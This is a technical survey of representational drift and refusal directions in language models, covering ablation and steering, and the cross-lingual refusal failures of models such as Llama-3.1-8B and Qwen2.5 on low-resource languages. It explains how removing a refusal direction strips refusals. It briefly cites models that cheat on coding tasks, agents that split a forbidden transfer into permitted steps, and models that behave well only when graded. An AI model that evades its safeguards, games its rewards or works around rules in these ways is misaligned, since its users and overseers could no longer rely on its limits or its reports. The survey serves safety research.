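# Representational drift between kinds of input as a possible cause of alignment failure in language models

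## How a model's internal space holds meaning

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and computes its reply from them. In research on language models, representational drift is the difference between the numbers one model produces for two sets of inputs with the same meaning. A request for help with a burglary means the same thing in English and in Hausa, but the model can produce quite different numbers for the two versions, and it may refuse the English request and answer the Hausa one.

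Developers teach models to refuse harmful requests during a late stage of training, usually called alignment training. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) describes this training as largely in English. In use, models also receive other kinds of input, such as text in a language with little presence online, a question at the end of a very long document, the working log of an agent that runs code, or text generated by another machine. One explanation for bad behaviour on such inputs is that the model represents them in a region of its internal space where the trained behaviour is not triggered. There are other serious explanations, and comparing them requires some geometry.

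### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. The lists then pass through a stack of layers; GPT-3, a large model of 2020, has 96. A layer does not replace the list it receives. It computes a correction and adds it, so the list at any depth is a running total of the starting numbers and everything the earlier layers have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream and describe it as a channel through which the layers communicate. Each layer makes two additions. Its attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and its multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network, works on the current token alone:

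x′ = x + Attention(x and the tokens before it)

x(next layer) = x′ + MLP(x′)

After the last layer the model converts the final list into a probability for every possible next token.

An activation is the list of numbers a model computes for one token at one layer. The list has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Researchers treat it as a point in a space with one dimension per entry. When two inputs produce points that are close together, the later layers receive nearly the same numbers.

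A single entry in the list may not mean anything by itself. Elhage and colleagues point out that if one rotated the whole residual stream, and rotated the weights that read from it and write to it in the same way, the model's behaviour would not change. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are lines through activation space along which a concept such as harmfulness varies. A direction can involve every entry in the list.

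### Finding a direction

The usual method subtracts one average from another. A researcher runs the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, records the activation at one layer and one token position near the end of each prompt, averages each set, and takes the difference:

r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

The result, r, is the harmfulness direction. Its length is the distance between the two averages. Dividing r by its length gives r̂, a vector of length 1 that points in the same direction.

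The projection of an activation h onto the direction r̂ is h · r̂, computed by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) call this number the harmfulness score in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. The direction is constructed so that harmful prompts score higher on average than harmless ones, at least among the prompts used to compute it.

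A difference of means captures every difference between the two sets, including unintended ones. For example, in the data used in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), 84% of the harmful instructions ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones. In 71 of 75 training runs, the last token of the instruction explained the scores along the "harm" direction. Such a direction could appear to fail in a new language only because the translations end differently.

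### The refusal direction

Much of the later work takes its method from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged activations over 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and at each formatting token after the user's instruction. This produced many candidate directions, and they used another 32 instructions of each kind to pick the most effective one.

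They then used the direction in two ways. Steering adds it to the activations, with a strength α that the researcher chooses (Arditi and colleagues simply added r at its natural length):

h ← h + αr

Ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along it:

h ← h − (h · r̂) r̂

Models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful test instructions largely stopped refusing when the direction was ablated at all layers and tokens. Adding the direction at one layer made them refuse harmless requests. One steered model, asked for three health benefits of yoga, refused on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Ablation barely changed general ability. Llama-3 70B scored 79.9 on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, before a permanent weight edit equivalent to ablation, and 79.8 after it.

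Researchers call a harmfulness direction the refusal direction when moving along it changes refusal in this way. The name describes the direction's effect, and Arditi and colleagues allowed that their directions might represent "harm" or "danger", or nothing that has a simple name. A later paper, *HARC* (2026), extracts separate harmfulness and refusal directions and finds that in Llama-3.1-8B they diverge most in the late layers, so an input can score high on harm and low on refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) extracts a separate direction for each category of refusal. It presents steering and ablation as tests of whether a direction is relevant, which is a weaker claim than causal mediation.

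Ablation sets the score to zero, which may be a value the model never produces in normal use. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) reports a model that produced nonsense after ablation. A change in behaviour after ablation can therefore come from damage to the model as well as from the loss of a concept.

### Comparing two kinds of input

Researchers use several measures to test whether a direction found using English prompts still works in another language, and these measures can give conflicting results.

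A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to detect some property of the input or of the model's state. It is often just a weighted sum of the activation values with a cut-off. If a probe trained on English prompts also sorts Hausa prompts correctly without retraining, the model encodes the property in roughly the same place for both languages. The probe's success does not show that the model uses this information.

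AUC (area under the curve) measures how well a score ranks inputs. It is the chance that a random harmful input scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. When the scores in each class follow a bell curve, AUC has a short formula, which *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) derives in the setting of medical imaging:

AUC = Φ( (mean harmful − mean harmless) / √(variance harmful + variance harmless) )

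Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. AUC depends on the means only through their difference, so adding the same amount to every score does not change it. But if a model's refusals depend on a fixed threshold, such a shift can make it refuse nothing, even with a perfect AUC.

Cosine similarity compares the headings of two directions, a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine similarity between two directions is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Sampling noise keeps it below 1 even when both directions represent the same concept in the same language. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, independently extracted one English direction twice, and the two versions had a similarity of 0.969. Similarities between languages need a same-language baseline like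 this for comparison.

The retained component takes length into account as well. Oppong and colleagues compute the harmful-harmless difference in the other language, r(other), and measure how much of the English gap it reproduces along the English direction:

retained component = (r(English) · r(other)) / (r(English) · r(English))

This equals the cosine similarity times the ratio of the two lengths. A language can score low because its gap points in a different direction or because the gap is small, and the score is negative when the two directions are more than 90 degrees apart. Like AUC, the score is unaffected by any shift that moves harmful and harmless inputs equally, so Oppong and colleagues advise analysing the raw position of the inputs separately from the gap between harmful and harmless ones.

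### Swapping activations between inputs

These measures describe where inputs sit in the model's internal space. To learn how a position affects the model's output, researchers change it through steering, ablation or activation patching, which replaces activations from one input with those from another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the method with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting chosen activations with the saved ones. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, the overwritten activations carry information about the landmark. Whatever the two prompts share, such as the language and the type of question, stays constant.

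Patching activations from an input where the model shows a behaviour into one where it doesn't tests whether those activations are enough to restore the behaviour. If a model refuses a harmful request in English but answers it in Hausa, this test would insert activations from the English run into the Hausa run and check whether the model then refuses. Patching in the opposite direction tests whether the behaviour depends on those activations. The two results can differ, for example when refusal requires two components to work at once. Disrupting either component then prevents refusal, but repairing only one doesn't restore it if both are faulty.

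### The Assistant Axis

Refusal is a narrow piece of behaviour. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction that captures the broader character a model presents. They told three open models to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and put the same 240 questions to each. A second model judged which replies stayed fully in role. For each role they averaged the activations over those replies, and did the same for the model answering as itself. Then they took a difference of means once more:

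Assistant Axis = mean activation of the default assistant − mean of the role activations

A high projection means the model is near its usual assistant state. When Lu and colleagues steered models away from that state, the models more readily took on other identities. The researchers also tried a gentler intervention, activation capping, which raises projections that fall below a floor and leaves higher ones unchanged. Because the floor is fixed, capping relies on ordinary assistant behaviour having about the same projection for every kind of input.

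### Three senses of "drift"

Neuroscientists were the first to use the term "representational drift", which they applied to change over time. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* describes a study in which Driscoll and colleagues recorded from mice that already ran a maze almost perfectly. Over days, neurons in the parietal cortex gradually changed which places they responded to, and a decoder fitted to one day's recordings was less accurate on more distant days. *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* notes that behaviour stays stable under this kind of drift. *Stable task information from an unstable neural population* gives one possible reason, which is that the activity may move in dimensions that carry no information about the task, so whatever reads the signal is unaffected. Activity in a language model could also move in such dimensions.

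Weight drift is change in a model's activations because further training altered the model. The input stays fixed and the weights move. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, measure it by projecting the change onto a safety direction ŝ, which runs from compliance to refusal:

d = (h(fine-tuned) − h(base)) · ŝ

Researchers trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on 10,000 harmless examples of mathematics, code and general reasoning. The share of harmful test requests that the larger model fulfilled rose from 13% to 25%, and its activations moved away from refusal in all the layers the researchers had singled out. The smaller model's share rose from 10% to 20%, but some of its layers moved toward refusal and others away from it, so the average displacement was close to zero. Total distance is also a poor guide to how harmful a model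 has become. *Safety Anchor* (2026) describes a training run in which overall drift hardly changed between two checkpoints while a harmfulness score rose from 12 to 59.

Weight drift can also make any monitor that reads activations less accurate. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) reports that a fixed safety classifier's AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.51 when its inputs were perturbed to imitate model updates.

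From here on, representational drift means a difference in a fixed model's internal representations between kinds of input, not a change over time or through training. Oppong and colleagues use "drift" in this way when they take two prompts with the same harmful intent, one translated literally and one reworded for local culture, and subtract one raw score from the other. The "persona drift" of Lu and colleagues, a slide away from the assistant state during a conversation, also happens inside a fixed model, but there the content of the input changes along with its form.

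### What a case has to show

An alignment failure counts as an effect of representational drift only if it meets three conditions.

Drift between two kinds of input explains a failure only if the inputs mean the same thing. This is hard to ensure, since a poor translation can make a harmful request milder, and a task that comes with tools may differ from the chat request it resembles. The inputs' activations must also differ by more than those of two inputs of the same kind, and this difference must cause the change in behaviour. Aziz and colleagues define a low-resource language as one with under 0.1% of the pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Such a language might both shift the activations and make the model less able to understand the request, in which case the shift and the failure would occur together without one causing the other.

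*LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) gives an example of how to test these ideas. It pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless counterpart and writes both in plain and transformed text, making four inputs. A probe trained on the plain pair then scores the transformed pair to check whether the transformation displaces the model's internal representations. Patching activations from the plain run into the transformed run checks whether that displacement causes the alignment failure.

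### A worked example in two dimensions

Displacement can make a trained behaviour fail in more than one way, as a hypothetical model whose activations have two coordinates can show. Familiar harmful inputs centre on (4, 0) and familiar harmless ones on (0, 0), so the harmfulness direction is the horizontal axis. Inputs scatter around each centre with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each coordinate. The model refuses when the first coordinate exceeds 2 and ignores the second. It then receives inputs of an unfamiliar kind that have the same meanings as the familiar ones.

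| Case | Harmful centre | Harmless centre | Cosine with old direction | Retained component | AUC on old direction | Harmful inputs refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | (4, 0) | (0, 0) | 1 | 100% | about 1 | practically all |
| Offset | (1.5, 3) | (−2.5, 3) | 1 | 100% | about 1 | under 1% |
| Shrinkage | (1, 3) | (0.2, 3) | 1 | 20% | 0.998 | practically none |
| Rotation | (0, 4) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0% | 0.5 | practically none |

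In the offset case both groups have moved by the same amount, 2.5 to the left and 3 up. The upward shift is harmless because the refusal rule ignores it; an input moved only upward, to (4, 3), would still be refused. The leftward shift carries harmful inputs below the threshold. Every measure of the gap between the groups is still perfect, so the problem is visible only in the raw scores. It can be fixed easily, either by lowering the threshold to −0.5 for these inputs or by steering them, adding 2.5 along the old direction. But the correction must apply only to the displaced inputs, so someone has to detect the unfamiliar kind first. Adding 2.5 to familiar harmless inputs would raise their scores from 0 to 2.5, and the model would refuse them all.

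Shrinkage reduces the gap between harmful and harmless inputs from 4 to 0.8. Harmful inputs still almost always score higher than harmless ones, because 0.8 is large relative to the spread of 0.2, and AUC is Φ(0.8/√0.08), or 0.998. Steering every input by a fixed amount is now risky, because adding 3 returns harmful inputs to their old score of 4 but raises harmless ones to 3.2, well into the range where the model refuses. A new threshold at 0.6 works better and misjudges about 2% of each group. A classifier with that threshold could also decide which inputs to steer. With a spread of 0.8 instead of 0.2, however, AUC would drop to 0.76, the best threshold would misjudge about 31% of each group, and the model would need further training to separate the groups.

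Under rotation, the model separates harmful inputs from harmless ones as widely as before, but along the vertical axis, which the refusal rule does not use. Changing the threshold on the old score does not help, because both groups score about zero. Adding the old direction to every input's representation makes the model refuse everything. To fix the problem, developers need enough labelled examples of the new kind of input to find the new direction. They then need to link that direction to refusal, either through further training or with a classifier that steers only the inputs it flags. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, looks for this sort of divergence in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. *MMAligner* (2026) examines a similar question for models that take images as well as text, namely whether such inputs merely move along the existing safety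 direction or whether the mechanism learned from text no longer applies.

Real displacements can mix the three. If the harmful centre is at (0.5, 2) and the harmless one at (−1, 0), the old score still ranks the two groups almost perfectly, and moving the threshold to −0.25 would restore nearly every refusal. This is true even though the new direction has a cosine of only 0.6 with the old one and the retained component is only 37.5%, which could be mistaken for a serious breakdown.

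## Three explanations of why aligned behaviour fails on unfamiliar inputs

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of displacement causes real models to fail. Some think alignment training covered too small a part of activation space. Others think unfamiliar inputs still produce a signal for harm, but one too weak to trigger a refusal. A third group thinks position in activation space is a by-product of something else, such as the role the model is playing.

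### Training that covered too little

A model learns most of what it can do in pre-training, by predicting text of almost every kind in many languages. Alignment training uses far fewer examples and, according to the coverage explanation, attaches refusal to the region of activation space that those examples occupy. A model can then understand a harmful request whose activations fall outside that region and still not refuse it. The idea goes back to *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposed "mismatched generalization", the failure of safety training to extend to a domain where the model already has capabilities.

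Oppong and colleagues make this case for African languages, using English as an internal control. Their models separate harmful English prompts from harmless ones cleanly, so a failure in Hausa or Twi can't mean that the models have no safety boundary. The researchers conclude that harmful prompts in these languages "fail to enter" the boundary. In one example, a model complied with a harmful request and replied in fluent Swahili. It had evidently understood the request, so they locate the fault in the step from understanding to refusal. They describe their evidence as correlational and recommend activation patching as a test.

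A simplified calculation shows why training might have such a local effect. Suppose a layer multiplies each activation h by a matrix of weights W. For training example i, with activation hᵢ, let gᵢ be the direction in which a change to the layer's output would increase the training error fastest. One training step, of size η, changes the weights by

ΔW = −η Σ gᵢ hᵢᵀ

and so changes the layer's output for a new activation h by

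ΔW h = −η Σ gᵢ (hᵢ · h)

The effect of each training example on the new input is proportional to the dot product of their activations. In the two-dimensional example, familiar harmful inputs centred on (4, 0), and the dot product of that point with itself is 16. The dot product of (4, 0) with an input at (1, 3) is 4, so that input receives a quarter of the change. An input at (0, 4) receives none. The refusal rule in that example ignored the vertical coordinate. A model could learn such a rule because its alignment examples hardly varied in that direction. Pre-training had used the vertical direction too, so the model would still understand inputs that lay along it.

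Real models have many layers, and activations from very different inputs often share a large common component, so the training has some effect on almost all inputs. The coverage explanation requires only that this effect be too weak on unfamiliar inputs to produce a refusal.

The obvious remedy, adding alignment examples from the neglected regions, may be difficult when safe behaviour is complicated. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) describes experiments in which models learned quadcopter navigation and customer-management tasks by imitating either a safe or an unsafe teacher. The models copied both teachers about equally well on the training tasks, but those with the safe teacher had considerably more difficulty on new tasks.

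### A signal too weak to trigger refusal

A model that answers a harmful request in a low-resource language may have failed to detect the harm, or may have detected it and still not refused, and the answer alone doesn't show which. Aziz and colleagues argue that the second failure is more common in the models they studied. In low-resource languages, harmful prompts still score higher than harmless ones along a harmfulness direction computed from high-resource languages. But the harmful prompts score lower than their high-resource equivalents, and many fall below the range in which the model refuses.

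The case is stronger because the direction also affects behaviour. Removing it from the activations largely stopped the models from refusing harmful prompts in high-resource languages. Adding it in low-resource languages restored many refusals, though these languages needed a larger amount. Refusal therefore depends on the score that falls short.

In the worked example, lowering the threshold or steering could correct an offset. A real model's threshold is implicit in its weights, so developers cannot simply edit it. Aziz and colleagues put an adjustable threshold in a separate classifier, which determines whether to add or remove the harmfulness direction for each prompt. A handful of labelled examples from the new language was often enough to improve the threshold. Using the same examples to compute a new direction usually worked less well, which suggests that the old direction was still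 sound and only needed recalibrating.

Some of the remaining failures occurred because the classifier mistook a harmful prompt for a harmless one, and a better threshold might fix many of these. In the others, the classifier was right and the intervention added the direction, but the model answered anyway. A weak signal is not enough to explain these cases, since the intervention had strengthened it. Refusal could require both a high harmfulness score and an activation that is otherwise near the familiar region. If so, part of the coverage explanation would still hold. Aziz and colleagues also accept that a model may need to learn new representations where its harmful and harmless activations overlap heavily.

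The weak-signal explanation has support outside the study of languages. *MMAligner* presents evidence that the refusal boundary a model learned from text remains active when the input includes images. In *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, a probe trained on plain text could still detect harm in transformed text, but less clearly and in later layers. When the signal appears later, the model has fewer layers left to turn it into a refusal.

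Supporters of both explanations agree that the model often understands the request, but they disagree about what happens to the difference between harmful and harmless inputs. In its pure form, the coverage explanation corresponds to rotation in the worked example, where the difference lies along a direction that the refusal rule does not use. The weak-signal explanation corresponds to an offset or shrinkage. A low retained component is compatible with both explanations.

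### Location as a by-product

Other researchers attribute bad behaviour to causes that would operate even if the model represented unfamiliar inputs in the same region as familiar ones. They make three claims, and one can accept any of them without the others. Most were writing about conversations, agents or training in general, and did not set out to explain failures in low-resource languages.

One explanation is that aligned behaviour fails when an unfamiliar input cues the model to play a different character. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant. In their account, the Assistant occupies a default region in a larger space of characters, and the context can move the model to another part of that space. If so, an unusual format would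 be dangerous only if it cued a different character. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found that directions for factuality and ethics can reverse when a conversation casts the model in a role. A story on a similar theme, clearly presented as fiction, had much less effect, which suggests that the change is due to the role and not simply to the subject matter. The study did not examine refusal or establish the mechanism.

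"By-product" is an awkward term here because displacement along the directions that represent character traits can itself change behaviour. Marks and colleagues cite experiments in which adding a trait's representation to the activations changed how the model behaved. Only the rest of the displacement, such as the part that reflects the language of the input, would be a by-product.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) connects role and location even more closely. It represents the persona that a set of instructions evokes by the model's average activation under those instructions. Behaviour that a model learned under instructions close to its default state tended to spread to other instructions, while behaviour learned further away tended not to. When the researchers first trained a model to respond under a distant persona as it would by default, behaviour it later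 learned under that persona spread more widely. For this kind of context, role and distance may describe the same thing.

The finding also complicates the coverage explanation. If developers do alignment training in the default assistant state, its effects should spread to many roles that the examples never covered. But Zhao and colleagues varied only the instructions before the request, so their result leaves open whether alignment spreads across languages or document lengths.

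Another explanation is that training rewarded the wrong thing. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes systems that keep their abilities in a new situation but use them to pursue a goal their designers did not intend. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall a well-known example in which researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. Its behaviour looked correct until the coin was somewhere else. The agent could perceive the new level well and still fail, because it had never learned the intended goal.

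*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives a general account of how this happens. Training strengthens whatever internal computations lead to rewarded actions, including computations that are active only in certain contexts. One of the paper's examples is a model that cheats on coding tasks but behaves well in chat. This model's training covered code and rewarded cheating there, though the result could look like poor coverage, with good behaviour learned in chat but not in code. Adding more chat examples would not undo what the model learned from being rewarded for cheating.

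Højmark and colleagues tested how much a model's behaviour depends on what it has learned about its grader, the system that scores its answers. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on documents that gave opposite accounts of what the grader rewards, then tested both copies. Late in a training run that included no safety training, the model's honesty depended heavily on which account it had learned. Both copies received identical prompts, so a difference between kinds of input cannot explain the result. The researchers warn that such a model may behave well only where it detects that it is being graded.

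Agents can also learn bad habits from ordinary rewards. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) points out that training a computer-use agent only to complete tasks gives it no positive examples of when to stop. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that split a forbidden transfer into several permitted actions to do what the user had asked, although nobody had prompted them to evade the rule.

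The remaining claim is that the input lacks information the model would need in order to act safely. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, distinguish harmful text, where the harm is in the words, from harmful actions, where it depends on what the user has authorised. If auth(a) is the authority that an action a exercises and A is the authority the user granted, the action goes too far when

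auth(a) ⊄ A

For example, two people might tell an agent, in the same words, to delete their old files. One has authorised it to work in a single folder and the other in the whole account, but neither limit appears in the text. The model computes the same activations for both requests, so it has the same probability of taking each possible action, even though deleting files across the account would be acceptable to one user and harmful to the other.

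Li and Zhao conclude that training on inputs and outputs cannot teach this kind of safety, and that a separate program should check each action against the user's permissions. Their argument applies only when the input omits those permissions. A developer can often write them into the instructions, although this is difficult for open-ended tasks, and Li and Zhao list how to specify authority as an open problem. If the model ignores permissions stated in its instructions, the failure needs another explanation.

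### Telling the explanations apart

These explanations predict different results on four tests. A probe can fail because it no longer ranks inputs correctly or because its cut-off is in the wrong place, and only a ranking failure counts against the weak-signal explanation. "Resetting a threshold" here means adjusting the cut-off of a classifier that controls refusal, as Aziz and colleagues did.

Replacing the whole activation with one from a familiar input introduces the familiar location, a high harmfulness score and the usual assistant role all at once. If this restores refusal, the result fits the coverage, weak-signal and role explanations equally well. Adding only the harmfulness direction is a more specific test. If that restores refusal for harmful inputs while the rest of the activation is unchanged, the unfamiliar location cannot have been enough to prevent refusal.

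Distance is the weakest test, because the model's understanding may decline with distance too. A useful comparison would be between inputs that the model understands equally well.

The right explanation may also vary by kind of input. A weak signal could explain failures in Swahili, while missing permissions could explain the failures of an agent that deletes files. The table shows what to expect for a given kind of input if one explanation accounts for all the failures on it.

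| Explanation | Does a probe trained on familiar inputs still work? | Does resetting a threshold repair behaviour? | Does moving the activation repair it? | Does distance predict failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Poorly; a probe trained on the new inputs would do better | No | Yes, if it moves all the way to the familiar region | Yes |
| Weak signal | It ranks inputs well, but its old cut-off misses harmful ones | Yes, if harmful and harmless scores remain well separated | Yes, if harmful inputs move far enough along the old direction | Only distance along the harmfulness direction |
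| Role | Unreliably; scores may reverse on topics tied to the role | No | Yes, if it moves towards the assistant state | Only distance from the assistant state |
| Wrong behaviour rewarded | Yes, for harmfulness | No | Only if the move changes the model's representation of what earns reward | No |
| Missing information | Yes for harmful text, but it cannot detect excess authority | No | No | No |

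## Low-resource languages and whether harm is unrecognised or recognised and ignored

Researchers can test these explanations directly by translating a harmful request that a model refuses in English and comparing the model's internal representations of the two versions. Models answer many such requests in languages like Swahili or Tajik, and researchers disagree about whether the models detect the harm in these cases.

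### A refusal direction that many languages share

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, took the English prompts that Arditi and colleagues had used to find the refusal direction and translated them into 13 other languages with Google Translate. They named the collection PolyRefuse. Yoruba is the only one of these languages with very little training text. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, complied with 1.9% of 572 harmful test prompts in English, 3.5% in German, 25.0% in Japanese and 82.9% in Yoruba.

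Ablating the English refusal direction raised compliance in every language. Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked about as well, and compliance usually reached 90% or more. Adding a direction lowered compliance. Adding the English one stopped Google's Gemma-2-9B from complying at all in most languages, although in Yoruba its compliance fell only from 58% to 28%. The directions for different languages were roughly parallel at the layers where the researchers extracted them.

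If the direction is the same, something else must explain why so many translated requests succeed. Wang and colleagues found that harmful and harmless prompts lie closer together in other languages than in English, and that the harmful prompts a model answers lie between the harmless ones and the ones it refuses. They averaged the activations of the answered harmful prompts and subtracted the average for the refused ones. When they removed this difference from the answered prompts, compliance fell from 100% to 25% or less in each of six languages. This looks like the shrinkage case in the worked example.

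Their measure of separation, the silhouette score, fits that account less well. It compares how tightly each group clusters with how far apart the groups are, with a maximum of 1. In Llama, the score was 0.50 for English, 0.22 for German and 0.32 for Yoruba, although the model was far less safe in Yoruba than in German. The score uses the whole activation, so differences between the groups that are unrelated to refusal can raise it.

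The evidence that the directions are parallel also has a limit. Before computing a direction, the researchers gave each harmful prompt a refusal score, using the model's probabilities for the first token of its reply:

refusal score = log P(a token that typically opens a refusal) − log P(any other token)

They discarded harmful prompts with negative scores, meaning those to which the model was more likely than not to begin a reply other than a refusal. Because this filter tends to remove the harmful requests that the model fails to refuse, each direction describes requests that it was already likely to refuse.

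### Transfer that works better one way than the other

Ivanova repeated the procedure in October 2026 with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The model complied with 4.9% of harmful prompts in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Adding the English direction cut compliance to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik.

Ablation is harder to judge in a language where the model already complies with nearly everything, because compliance has little room to rise. Ivanova corrects for this by dividing the rise by the room available, where c is the compliance rate:

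Δ = (c after − c before) / (1 − c before)

A value of 100% means ablation removed every remaining refusal, and a negative value means the model refused more often afterwards. The table gives Δ for each pair of languages, calculated from the published compliance rates.

| Source of the direction | Tested in English | Tested in Belarusian | Tested in Bashkir | Tested in Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
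| English | 100% | 100% | 81% | 89% |
| Belarusian | 93% | 94% | 13% | 56% |
| Bashkir | 1% | 25% | −130% | −91% |
| Tajik | 30% | 63% | 6% | 0% |

Ivanova concludes that the Bashkir and Tajik directions do not reliably change refusal in any language. That is a little too strong for Tajik, whose direction removed 63% of the refusals in Belarusian. But the English direction clearly works much better on Tajik than the Tajik direction works on English. The figures for Bashkir and Tajik prompts are imprecise, because the model originally refused only about 70 prompts in Bashkir and 45 in Tajik.

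Noise is one likely reason for the asymmetry. If the model hardly distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts in Bashkir, accidental differences between the two sets make up more of the computed direction. The silhouette scores are consistent with this explanation, at 0.36 for English, 0.07 for Tajik and 0.05 for Bashkir. English prompts may give a cleaner estimate of a direction that the model uses in all these languages.

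At layer 30, where the study extracted its directions, the Bashkir and English directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.01. Bashkir came closest to English at around layers 35 to 40, and Tajik at around layers 20 to 25. Comparing languages at one fixed layer can therefore miss a signal that is present at other layers. Translation errors may add to the differences, because Ivanova checked the machine translations using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, without native command of any of the three languages tested.

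### Harm that registers without causing refusal

Aziz and colleagues expanded PolyRefuse to 23 languages, six of them low-resource: Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages, 78.9% in an intermediate group and 43.9% in the low-resource group. They refused only about 10% of harmless prompts in the low-resource languages, so they were still generally helpful. The worst case was Qwen in Amharic, which refused 4.4% of harmful prompts and 5.4% of harmless ones, so its refusals gave no sign that it could tell them apart.

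The models' activations distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones. The researchers computed one harmfulness direction from ten high-resource languages and used it to score prompts in all 23 languages. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages and far above chance in the rest. Several of the high values came from languages in which a model refused less than a quarter of harmful prompts. Ablating the same direction cut refusal in high-resource languages to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two models.

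The AUC may still overstate how well the models recognise harm. The harmful prompts in PolyRefuse come from collections built to test safety, and the harmless ones come from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. The two sources differ in subject and style, and many of those differences survive translation into every language. The scores could therefore separate harmful from harmless prompts partly because of these differences.

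The refusal rates can make a model that writes Amharic badly look more dangerous than it is. An AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, labelled the replies under instructions to count garbled or irrelevant text as a failure to refuse. People checked 600 of the labels and agreed with 92.5% of them. Most of the errors were answers that the judge had mistaken for refusals.

### Setting a threshold for each language

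Since harmfulness scores shift downward in low-resource languages, the classifier that controls steering may need a different threshold for each one. To build it, Aziz and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction for each of the ten high-resource languages and reduced these to a ten-dimensional space that captures what they have in common. They then trained the classifier on positions in that space, using high-resource examples plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts from the target language. With g(x) as the classifier's score for a prompt, τ as its threshold and v̂ as the pooled direction, the intervention is:

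if g(x) > τ: h ← h + λv̂

otherwise: h ← h − (h · v̂) v̂

The amount added, λ, is the distance from the lower quartile of harmless scores to the upper quartile of harmful scores in high-resource languages. It is the same for every target language.

The researchers measured selectivity, the percentage of harmful prompts refused minus the percentage of harmless ones refused. Their method scored 54.5, refusing 67.2% of harmful prompts and 12.7% of harmless ones. Two earlier steering methods scored lower with the same data. CAST, which steers when a similarity score crosses a threshold, scored 33.6, no better than the unmodified models' average of 34.0. AdaSteer, which adjusts the strength of steering to each prompt, scored 6.8 because it refused over half of the harmless prompts.

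| Model | Selectivity, unmodified | With high-resource examples only | With 64 target-language examples added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

A classifier calibrated only on high-resource languages made Llama less selective, while using 64 local examples made it more selective than it was originally. Those examples also help set the classifier's weights, so the improvement does not come from the threshold alone. But in a separate experiment that kept the pooled direction fixed and moved only the threshold, one or two examples of each kind were often enough to improve classification.

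Calibration may not always require examples from the language itself. For Gemma, a classifier tuned on one low-resource language had an average F1 of 0.912 on that language and 0.908 on the others. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect.) For Llama, the average fell from 0.804 on the tuning language to 0.628 on the others. Someone deploying a model would therefore have to check whether calibration on one language works for others.

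### Prompts that steering did not fix

After the intervention, Gemma still failed to refuse 9% of harmful prompts in the six languages, Qwen 37% and Llama 52%. Of the prompts each model failed to refuse, the classifier had missed 94% in Gemma but had flagged 68% in Qwen and 50% in Llama. The method added the direction for the flagged prompts, but the models still did not refuse them.

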